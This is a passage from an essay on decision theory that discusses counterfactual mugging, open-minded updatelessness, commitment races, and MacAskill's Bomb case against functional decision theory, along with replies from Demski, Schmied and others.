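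It also doesn't come from comparing whole policies, as Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, instead of acts, as in equation (4). In Nesov's problem only the agent's answer on tails matters, so both methods lead her to pay. The methods can give different results if the predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and gives $10,000 only to someone who would pay both times. Always paying is worth $9,900, so an agent who compares whole policies pays both times. An agent who compares acts chooses her answer on tails while holding her answer on heads fixed. If she expects to refuse on heads, paying on tails would lose her $50 on average, so she may refuse both times.

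### Whose beliefs should judge the commitment

With an ordinary coin, the exact starting probability of tails hardly matters, because paying is the better policy for anyone who began with one below about 99%. The agent's original expectations about predictors matter much more.

Another commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* to pay the first one. Suppose the agent will meet one of the two, and her starting probability of meeting No-mega is *n*. A policy of paying is worth (1 − *n*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *n* × $10,000, so she should refuse if *n* is above about 33%. If *n* was 40%, she should still refuse when the first predictor turns up, even though she then knows that No-mega isn't coming. One reader thought it was obviously wrong to rely on old beliefs in this way.

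Meacham considers three places that the initial beliefs in his theory might come from:

- **The agent's first beliefs.** He is uncomfortable with this option because it seems arbitrary to prefer her first beliefs to, say, her last ones.
- **The beliefs she ought to have with no evidence at all.** Philosophers call these *ur-priors*, and Meacham finds them more attractive. Some philosophers think that everyone should have the same ur-priors, while others think that they can reasonably differ.
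- **The initial beliefs of an ideal person in her situation.** Meacham credits this suggestion to Dennis Whitcomb.

He also describes a variant for an agent who doesn't know what her initial beliefs were. She averages over the initial beliefs she now thinks she might have had, and uses her present values instead of her initial ones.

Some object that an agent should rely on her present beliefs. Meacham makes the charge of circularity described earlier, and also replies that cohesive decision theory does take account of what she has learned, because her strategy can prescribe different acts for different present beliefs.

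This answers the charge that she ignores her evidence, but she still gives weight to $10,000 that she knows she won't receive. Counterfactual mugging also gives little support to Meacham's appeal to intuition, because even Nesov, who presents the argument for paying, concedes that giving up the $100 seems absurd from the agent's present position.

Ur-priors also have a practical drawback, which *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) illustrates with a place called Lizard World. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT first proposed by Wei Dai.) Suppose an agent's starting beliefs gave her a 50% chance of living among lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on updated beliefs. She then learns that she lives on Earth, where there are no such lizards. If the lizards' reward is large enough, UDT still requires her to refuse the mugger, for the sake of a reward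 she knows she won't get.

Demski points out that an agent needs broad starting beliefs to learn what her world is like, and such beliefs give some weight to many strange worlds. Ur-priors are especially prone to this problem because they exclude all the evidence that would make the lizards improbable. Using the beliefs she held just before the toss would avoid the problem, but then someone has to explain why she should go back exactly that far.

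### Setting aside less of what one knows

One response is to let the agent correct her starting beliefs without fully updating them. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) consider an agent who fixes her policy before she has thought of every relevant possibility. In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who perfectly predicts her policy and moves first. Each driver can dare or swerve. Alice gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they both dare and crash.

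A normal driver swerves if he foresees that Alice will dare whatever he does, but a crazy driver always dares. If Alice's starting probability that the driver is crazy is *c*, always daring is worth −10 × *c* to her. Swerving whenever he dares is worth −1, because both kinds of driver would then dare. She should therefore always dare if *c* is below 1/10.

Suppose it has never occurred to Alice that the other driver might be crazy. She decides always to dare, and thinks of the possibility only when she sees him dare. If she is *closed-minded*, she sticks to her policy and crashes. If she is *open-minded*, she asks what probability she should have given to crazy drivers at the start, and swerves if the answer is more than 1/10. She remains updateless because she is only filling a gap in her starting beliefs, not counting his daring as evidence that he is crazy.

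Open-mindedness can leave an agent open to exploitation. A normal driver can foresee that if he dares, Alice will think of crazy drivers and swerve, so he dares, and she gets −1 when a closed-minded agent would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best by her corrected starting beliefs and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They would rather follow that policy.

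An agent who had never imagined counterfactual mugging is in a similar position to Alice. If she is open-minded, she adds the offer to her starting beliefs, with an even chance of heads, and pays. But then she should also add No-mega once someone mentions him. Macé and colleagues leave open how she should set such probabilities.

Their proposal doesn't let the agent take account of how the coin landed, however long ago that was. Demski imagines a predictor who returns every week for ever and asks for another $100 because of the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have brought the agent $10,000 every week instead. Judged by the agent's starting beliefs, every payment is as good a deal as the first. After a hundred weeks the agent has paid $10,000, and Demski suspects that many people who would have paid once will feel foolish by then. They may feel even more foolish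 if the predictor used a digit of π instead of a coin.

Demski describes a rule called *eventual learning*, under which the agent judges policies by beliefs that lag behind her current ones. If the lag is always a year, she pays during the first year after a coin toss, then stops because the lagging beliefs now include the result. If the predictor tosses a new coin every week, those beliefs never include the latest toss, so she keeps paying. Demski offers the rule mainly to show how easily UDT can fail to learn, and does not endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

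The obvious objection is that an agent who updates at all has a reason to make herself stop. Demski replies that nobody has proved that a UDT agent would keep her own rule either. If people can see that she will make trades with imaginary lizards, she may see it too and want to change her rule.

Demski also doubts that an agent should trust her starting beliefs just because they are hers. Suppose engineers want an AI that follows UDT to use humanity's starting beliefs, and they have narrowed these down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. They would want the AI to find out which candidate is right, even though it isn't supposed to update on coin tosses. Demski thinks people are in much the same position, since they are still working out which starting beliefs they should have.

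This gives a reason to update on some things and not others, but no precise rule for deciding which. Demski speculates that the weight of each hypothesis could come from something like a fair bargain among the hypotheses, which would limit how much an agent sacrifices for the sake of any far-fetched world. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* lists Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) as the most recent work on combining the advantages of updating and not updating.

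### When both sides commit early

Starting beliefs cause a different problem when the other party can also commit. Suppose two people are dividing $10, as in the ultimatum game, and either can commit to demanding $9. If neither commits, each gets $5.

| | The other hasn't committed | The other has committed to $9 |
|---|---|---|
| She waits | $5 | $1 |
| She commits to $9 | $9 | $0 |

Let *c* be her probability that the other person has already committed. Waiting is worth $5 × (1 − *c*) + $1 × *c*, and committing is worth $9 × (1 − *c*), so she should commit if *c* is below 80%. If the other person reasons the same way, they both get nothing, although they could have had $5 each by waiting.

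Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences will often be under pressure to commit early. Each gives in to commitments it knows the other has made, so each gains by committing before it learns what the other has done. This advantage depends on how much each knows about the other rather than on who acts first in time. Each would also like to think for longer, but thinking about the other might reveal a commitment that it would then be best to give in to. They may therefore commit while they still understand very little.

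Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to really commit himself. People make Schmied's great commitment before working out what it covers, so they also risk regretting it later.

An FDT agent avoids the clash when the other person is its exact copy. The two settle for $5 each, for the same reason that FDT twins cooperate.

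Two FDT agents who reason differently may do worse. If each believes that the other will foresee a firm demand and give way, both will demand $9. Neither has to commit first, but the result is the same as if they had raced to do so. An FDT agent needn't fear learning about the other person, since she can follow a policy of ignoring what she learns. But she still has to choose that policy using her starting beliefs, which may be wrong.

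A better policy might be to refuse unfair demands. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) argued that refusing such a demand punishes the earlier decision to make it, which discourages people from racing to commit. Suppose an agent who would accept $1 is always offered $1, while an agent who would refuse it gets $5 if her policy deters the other person and nothing if it doesn't. Refusing is then better on average if it deters the other person more than 20% of the time. It can't deter someone who committed without considering how she would respond.

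The two sides also have to agree on what is fair. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. Neither is trying to exploit the other, but they use different standard formulas for a fair division, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war. FDT doesn't specify which formula to use, and neither does the advice to do whatever it would have been good to be committed to.

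The 2025 post proposes a way to reduce the losses from such disagreements. Each side commits to a share of a pie before looking at the other's commitment. If the demands add up to more than 100%, each side destroys the part of the other's share that exceeds what its own demand left over, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own final share falls short of its demand. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47%. If both demand *d* per cent, each keeps 200 − 3*d* per cent, so they keep 20% each at 60% and nothing at two-thirds. The rule is therefore useful only if their ideas of a fair share were already close.

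The post's author later found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent can benefit from making an exception for an opponent who committed to an extreme demand without foreseeing that exception, because giving in to such an opponent does not encourage the demand. But if enough agents make the exception, extreme demands succeed after all, so the race begins again.

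## Whether it is rational to carry out a ruinous commitment

An agent who pays in counterfactual mugging gives up $100 because paying was a good policy before the coin landed. The same reasoning can require her to give up her life. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes such a case, called Bomb, and treats it as one of several fatal problems for FDT.

### Bomb

An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, forecast her choice by running a simulation of her. The predictor put a bomb in the left box if the forecast was "Right" and put nothing there if it was "Left". Only one in a trillion trillion of the predictor's forecasts is wrong. The predictor also left a note saying that the forecast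 was "Right" and that the bomb is in the left box. The agent is alone in the universe and will never face another predictor, so taking the left box can't protect her reputation or help her do better next time.

An agent who follows CDT or EDT pays the $100. MacAskill says an FDT agent takes the bomb. If her procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, the left box would be empty, and she would save $100.

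Whether FDT gives this advice depends on what the simulated agent saw, as a commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out. If the simulated agent saw an empty left box, she would have taken it, since it was free and harmless. In that case, a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the forecast was wrong. The forecast also didn't depend on what she would do on seeing a bomb, so FDT recommends paying the $100. It recommends the left box only if the predictor was forecasting what she would do on seeing a bomb there.

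Schmied rewrote the case as Bomb* to remove this ambiguity. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in the left one. There is no note or mention of a simulation. The right box holds a glitter bomb, so taking it means a few hours of cleaning instead of losing $100. Schmied compares the case to the transparent Newcomb problem, but an FDT agent in that problem nearly always sees the million and has to leave $1,000 behind. In Bomb* she almost never sees a bomb, so her position is closer to that of someone who refuses to pay a blackmailer and therefore rarely gets a blackmail letter.

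### What the policy saves and what the act costs

Let *D* be the cost to the agent of burning to death, and keep MacAskill's $100 as the price of the right box. She takes the left box whenever it is empty, so her policies differ only in what she does on seeing a bomb. Before the forecast, they have these expected costs:

- Take the left box even with a bomb in it: 10⁻²⁴ × *D*
- Take the right box if there is a bomb: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100

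The first policy is better as long as *D* is less than about $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If *D* is $1,000,000, the value that Yudkowsky and Soares put on survival in their examples, the costs are:

| Policy | Expected cost before the forecast | Cost once she sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Left even with a bomb | $0.000000000000000001 | $1,000,000 |
| Right if there is a bomb | $100 | $100 |

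An agent who sees the bomb and follows the first policy therefore loses $999,900 more than she needs to. The policy would have saved her $100 in almost every other case.

If no sum of money could make up for such a death, the second policy is better even in advance, and the conflict disappears. But people who cross a busy road to save a few dollars accept far larger risks than this one. Schmied tells readers who would have refused the gamble in advance to imagine a milder outcome, since the structure of the case stays the same.

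Another commenter on MacAskill's post suspected that the example relies on people's difficulty with tiny probabilities. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making errors more common. At an error rate of 1%, the policy of taking the left box costs $10 on average and the alternative costs $99. But an agent who sees the fine in the left box and takes it anyway still loses $900 more than she has to. That still looks odd, so the objection to FDT doesn't rest only on the horror of the bomb.

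The horror and the tiny error rate do make the case a poor guide to practice. The thought experiment has to rule out doubts that any sane person would have. Schmied remarks that anyone who found herself in this position should wonder whether she had gone mad. Suppose there is a small probability that the story about the predictor is false and the bomb would be there whatever the agent's policy. If *D* is $1,000,000 and this probability is above 0.01%, the first policy costs more than $100 on average, and FDT itself recommends the right box.

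### The argument from precommitment

The case that Yudkowsky and Soares make for acting, predictably, as though one had precommitted applies equally to the bomb. It can be set out in three steps:

1. It is rational for the agent to bind herself, before the forecast, to taking the left box whatever she sees.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is rational to perform that act without being bound.
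3. So it is rational for her to take the left box when she sees the bomb.

A CDT or EDT agent who heard about the boxes early enough would pay almost $100 for a device that forced her to take the left one, so the dispute is again over the second premise. Yudkowsky and Soares support that premise by saying that only the action matters for practical purposes, and that an agent tends to get rich if she predictably acts as she would have bound herself to act.

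The word "predictably" describes a lasting trait, which normally keeps the bomb out of the box. Once the bomb is there, the agent gains nothing by acting on the trait. The argument therefore needs the further claim that an act is rational whenever it comes from the best trait to have.

The second premise is also too broad. Suppose a billionaire pays $1,000 to anyone who installs a device that will later make them burn a $100 note. It is rational to install the device, but someone who burns a $100 note without it loses $100. Yudkowsky and Soares could limit the premise to cases where the benefit comes from a forecast of the act rather than from the binding. Bomb meets that condition, so they would still have to defend the limited premise in that case.

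### Rational irrationality

Parfit used the phrase "rational irrationality" for cases in which someone has good reason to make herself act irrationally. In his best-known example, which he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer influence him. The robber can see this and has nothing to gain by carrying out his threat. Taking the drug was rational, but that does not make the man's ravings under its influence rational.

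A supporter of FDT can reply that the man needs the drug only because the robber expects a sane person to give in. If he were sane and known to ignore threats, he would not need it. That is a fair point about the robber, but it assumes that a sane person could have good reason to ignore the threat, which the second premise was supposed to establish.

Schwarz says it is standard lore in decision theory that people would sometimes be better off irrational. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no risk of further demands. The blackmailer predicts who will pay with high but not perfect reliability. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because never having been blackmailed isn't one of the options. He admits this is not much of an objection, since Yudkowsky and Soares find paying irrational and neither side can prove its judgement from premises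 the other accepts.

MacAskill explains more fully how a good disposition can lead to a bad act. He distinguishes a *criterion of rightness*, which says what makes something right, from a *decision procedure*, which is a method for choosing. In chess, checkmate determines who has won, but a player does better by following rules of thumb about openings and piece values than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, a utilitarian may believe the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, yet do more good by keeping promises without calculating. MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which procedure makes its followers best off. CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, so he finds it odd to treat FDT as their rival.

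Under MacAskill's own proposal, Global CDT, one assesses acts, dispositions, rules and anything else separately by their expected effects. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for example because other people can tell who will cooperate. In Bomb, the right disposition is to take the left box, if the agent can acquire that disposition before the forecast, but the right act once she sees the bomb is to take the right box. MacAskill rejects the label "rational irrationality" because it suggests that a single thing is both rational and irrational, whereas he thinks a rational disposition produces an irrational act.

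The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the same distinction in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). He says other theories separate dispositions that benefit people from rational ones, and that the case for FDT assumes without argument that they are the same. In his own example, everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor simulates each person. She forecasts with 99.9% accuracy whether that person would, thirty years after waking, cut off a leg for no benefit. She wakes only those she thinks would do it.

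In advance, a policy of cutting off the leg is better if the agent values waking at least about 0.1% more than the leg. Bentham's Bulldog finds it crazy to actually cut it off thirty years later, when the agent is already certain to be awake. In Bomb, FDT can be defended on the grounds that an FDT agent will almost never meet the bomb. That defence fails in his example because 99.9% of FDT agents will wake up and later lose a leg.

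The sleepers do get something in return, as the hitchhiker does. Gauthier's test compares keeping a commitment with never having made it. By this test, a sleeper who had made such a commitment should keep it, because thirty years awake and the loss of a leg are better than never waking. The agent facing the bomb should break hers, because keeping it would kill her, while never having made it would have cost her $100. An agent with Gauthier's kind of resolve would therefore make FDT's choice in the leg case but not in Bomb.

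### Replies on behalf of FDT

MacAskill's verdict on Bomb rests on a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. Several commenters replied that this also forbids the hitchhiker from paying the driver, and that nobody who obeys it can make a credible promise without some means of enforcement. Their examples show that the principle is bad for someone who can foresee that she will follow it, but not that it is false, since a causal decision theorist already accepts that the hitchhiker should keep her money.

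Demski commented on MacAskill's post that the description of Bomb includes the predictor's failure rate, so the problem also includes all the cases in which the left box is empty. He argued that complaining about the one case with a bomb is like a gambler complaining that a bet at very good odds was irrational because it lost. The comparison is a good defence of the policy of taking the left box, but the gambler has already staked her money when she learns the result, whereas the agent who sees the bomb can still avoid it. Nobody would offer bets to a gambler who could withdraw her stake after seeing the result, so she has a reason to give up that power in advance. That doesn't explain why she should decline to use the power if she still has it.

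Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a correct theory to endorse its own use. CDT fails this test because it recommends replacing itself with a different procedure. They prefer to call a procedure "rational" only if the best theory of how to act endorses it. They count it in a theory's favour if it reveals its own flaws, but they don't consider a theory that recommends abandoning itself a strong candidate for the truth. FDT passes the test even when an agent is about to suffer for following it. An FDT agent who has received a blackmail letter does not want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay, because she reasons that a procedure that made such exceptions would attract more blackmail. By the same reasoning, an FDT agent who sees the bomb still endorses the rule she is following, even though it will lead to her death.

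One answer is MacAskill's distinction between whether a theory is correct and whether people should reason by it. Utilitarianism might imply that people should not reason as utilitarians, if doing so made them less trustworthy and so less able to do good, but that wouldn't make it false as an account of which acts are right. A theory also isn't correct just because it endorses itself, since the rule "always take the left-hand option and never revise this rule" does that too. MacAskill adds that which theory he would want his child to follow depends on the facts and on what he knows. He would hope she followed EDT or FDT if he couldn't see into a long-dead predictor's boxes, but CDT if he could see inside and she couldn't.

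In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues against accepting separate verdicts on acts and policies. He thinks of an agent as many parts and decisions with shared purposes, just as an animal's heart, teeth and search for food all help keep it alive. Good advice shouldn't set them against one another, but judging acts and dispositions separately does so in Bomb. Under CDT, the agent should pay almost $100 before the forecast for a lock that will keep her away from the right box if there is a bomb. When she sees the bomb, she should give nearly everything she has to break the lock.

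Demski contrasts two ways of approaching a decision problem. On the *advice stance*, one asks what somebody should do, given what she now believes. On the *design stance*, one puts a decision procedure into the problem and measures how well it does on average. The design stance favours taking the left box, because the average includes the trillion trillion cases that go well. Demski acknowledges the drawback that somebody has to supply the starting probabilities. A causal decision theorist can also deny that the two selves have different purposes. Both want the agent to live and keep her money, and they disagree about the lock only because the later one knows that the bomb is there.

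He made another point against Global CDT in his comments. If one can assess anything, one can assess what the agent's algorithm outputs when she sees a bomb. Changing that output also changes what a predictor running the same algorithm forecasts, so the best output is "Left". Global CDT then gives FDT's verdict about the output and CDT's verdict about the act. But the agent can take only one box and needs to know which verdict to follow.

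### Bound, or still choosing

Schmied seems to avoid this dispute because he doesn't claim that taking the bomb is rational. He suggests that decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about how people should force their future selves to be irrational. He needs only the first premise of the argument from precommitment.

If a device has locked the right box by the time the committed agent sees the bomb, she has to take the left one, so she has nothing to justify. If she can still take the right box, she needs a reason not to, and the fact that the commitment was useful before the forecast doesn't obviously give her one.

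Schmied imagines the thoughts of such an agent. She works out that her earlier self would have accepted a one in a trillion trillion risk of death to avoid an afternoon of cleaning. She cries, curses the dead predictor and wonders whether the rule is absurd. She lunges for the right box but stops with her hand a few inches away. She tells herself that she can't betray her past self and would hate herself if she did. Finally, she finds some honour in keeping the commitment, takes the left box and dies. Her stopping short suggests that she is psychologically bound, but her thoughts about honour and self-hatred suggest that she is choosing for reasons. Schmied says that whether a real person could keep the commitment when it means dying is an empirical question.

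The first reason is loyalty to one's past self. Schmied suggests that nobody could make plans without counting on her future self to cooperate. This is a sensible reason to keep most plans, but it is weak here. The agent's earlier self accepted the commitment as a means to stay alive and avoid the cleaning, and taking the bomb now achieves neither. A promise to a friend would be different, because the friend might still want her to keep it. The past self has no interests left that the act could serve, and she would have preferred the right box *given* that there was a bomb in the left one. The agent also can't be protecting her ability to make plans, since she is about to die.

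She might still value loyalty to her past self for its own sake, as some people value keeping their word even when nobody benefits. But only someone who actually made a commitment has this reason. An agent who first heard of predictors when she saw the boxes made no such commitment, yet hypothetical precommitment prescribes the same actions for her.

Her second reason, that she would hate herself, works differently because it changes the payoffs. Let *H* be how bad living with the betrayal would be for her, in dollars. The right box now costs her $100 + *H*, so she should take the bomb if *H* is greater than *D* − $100, which is $999,900 when *D* is $1,000,000. In that case CDT recommends the left box too, and the theories no longer disagree about the case. If the guilt would be less bad than that, she should take the right box and live with the guilt.

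Schwarz recommends this approach for designing successful agents. Someone facing blackmail, for example, may be so proud that she would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. Refusing is then her best option, and blackmailers who know this leave her alone. To build an agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would keep CDT as the theory of rational choice and make the agent care about others. The agent would still take both boxes in either version of Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

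Feelings of this kind are in effect a binding device, and they have the same limits as other devices. The agent must have them before the forecast, and they must be strong enough. If she would hate herself only because she thinks taking the right box is wrong, the feelings can't be her reason for thinking so, and she needs another. If somebody offered her a pill that would remove the guilt, she should, according to CDT, swallow it and take the right box.

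### The word "rational"

Wei Dai objected to Schmied's concession. Dai thought Schmied was asking supporters of FDT and similar theories to stop fighting over the meaning of "rational" so that their recommendations would be easier to accept. Dai considered the meaning much more important than the recommendations, because rationality is a core part of the question of what people should do. Dai argued that it makes no sense to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational when a more elegant account, on which people should always be rational, has not been ruled out.

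Schmied replied that he did not want people who already accept FDT to adopt commitment theory as their real view. He meant it as a way to discuss smaller claims first and leave the deepest disagreements for later. He also suggested saying that rationality has two sides, one about decisions and the other about commitments. Dai worried that any gain in acceptance would bring lasting confusion unless the compromise was easy to undo later. Dai asked how such conversations had gone in practice, and Schmied said he hadn't had any.

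Schmied notes that his two dimensions already divide decision theory in this way. This doesn't settle Dai's worry, because an agent can combine the two dimensions into a single rule. An updateless EDT agent, for example, never has to choose between being updateless and being evidential. Schmied's two sides of rationality, however, require opposite choices in the bomb case. If commitment takes priority, the agent ought to take the left box, and calling this "irrational" makes little difference. If decision takes priority, she ought to take the right box, and the commitment is only a device that failed to bind her.

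The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Schmied quotes, thinks that much of the disagreement between academic decision theorists and their critics comes from using words such as "right" in different senses. That may explain why the two sides so often talk past each other. But it can't explain the whole disagreement, because the answer an agent accepts determines whether it lives or burns.

### The chance of being the simulation

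Some defenders of FDT reply that the agent should not be so sure she will burn, because she might be the predictor's simulation, as with the transparent boxes. In that case, choosing "Left" would keep the bomb out of the real box. Stuart Armstrong argued in a comment on MacAskill's post that if the simulation also reads the note, an agent who reads it is almost certainly a simulation and should take the left box.

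This conclusion depends on what the agent already expects to do. Suppose there is one simulation, it sees a bomb, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to be any person who sees one. Suppose also that she cares about the real person as much as she cares about herself, and that *D* is $1,000,000.

If she expects to take the right box, then both the simulated and the real person will almost certainly see a bomb, so she has an even chance of being either. Taking the left box would cost $500,000 on average, because half the time she would be real and would die. Taking the right box costs $100, so she takes it. If she expects to take the left box, a real person would see a bomb only once in a trillion trillion times, so she is practically certain to be the simulation. Choosing "Right" would then put a bomb in the left box, which the real person is going to take, so she chooses "Left". In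 both cases she does what she expected to do, and Armstrong's "almost certainly" is true only of an agent who was already going to take the left box.

Bentham's Bulldog also objects that he knows he is conscious, and one can stipulate that the simulation isn't, so he can't be the simulation. But if the simulation reproduces his reasoning exactly, it too will conclude that it is conscious and choose "Right", and the predictor will plant the bomb. He also objects that a self-interested simulation would care about itself and not about someone outside. A commenter on MacAskill's post developed this objection, arguing that the simulation ends as soon as it chooses, so a selfish agent has something to lose only if she is real, and she should take the right box. Updateless decision theory can't easily represent such selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking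 which person in them is "me".

Another commenter answered that even a selfish person would want to commit herself to choosing the left box before opening her eyes. The first commenter agreed, but said that if she hadn't committed herself, it would still be rational for her to choose the right box, so the original disagreement remained despite the simulation.

The simulation reply doesn't apply to Schmied's version, because the predictor might have relied on notes about the agent's character, and notes don't contain a conscious copy of her who could be looking at a bomb. Armstrong himself held that an agent who knows that the predictor didn't simulate her should take the right box. One could insist that any accurate enough model of a conscious person must also be conscious, but this is a bold claim about minds, and FDT doesn't require it. Schmied thinks the simulation reply is useful for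 building intuition, but that supporters of FDT still have to say what an agent should do if she really is in the situation, and why.

### Whether the bomb is real

Schmied does not think commitment theory can answer whether it is rational to carry out a ruinous commitment. He says the theory ultimately fails because nobody can avoid metaphysics. In his view, justifying carrying out the commitment means taking a position on whether choices can change the past, whether alternative realities exist, or whether computations exist independently of the machines that run them.

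One reader who disliked his talk of changing the past suggested that the agent's decision can instead determine that the reality with the bomb always had negligible weight compared with the others. Schmied was sympathetic, but replied that this is also a metaphysical claim, because it implies that what the agent sees is almost certainly not real in some sense. The claim is also demanding, because an agent who justifies taking the left box by the chance that it contains no bomb has to put that chance above 99.99%, even if she values her life at only $1,000,000.

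Schmied has explored ways to make such doubt reasonable. In the discussion of *Stop Doing Decision Theory Without Metaphysics*, he considers the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of π. An agent who has worked out that the digit is even can't check the whole calculation in a single moment, so the digit might really be odd, in which case paying would benefit her. He also suggests that an agent might be a freak observer whose memories are all false, a possibility that would return her close to her starting beliefs every time she makes a decision.

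If the agent facing the bomb can't trust her eyes or her memory, she also can't trust what she remembers about the predictor, including that its forecasts fail only once in a trillion trillion times. A 0.01% doubt about the predictor was already enough to make FDT recommend the right box. To justify taking the left one, she has to be almost certain that the bomb isn't there and still have almost no doubt about the dead predictor.
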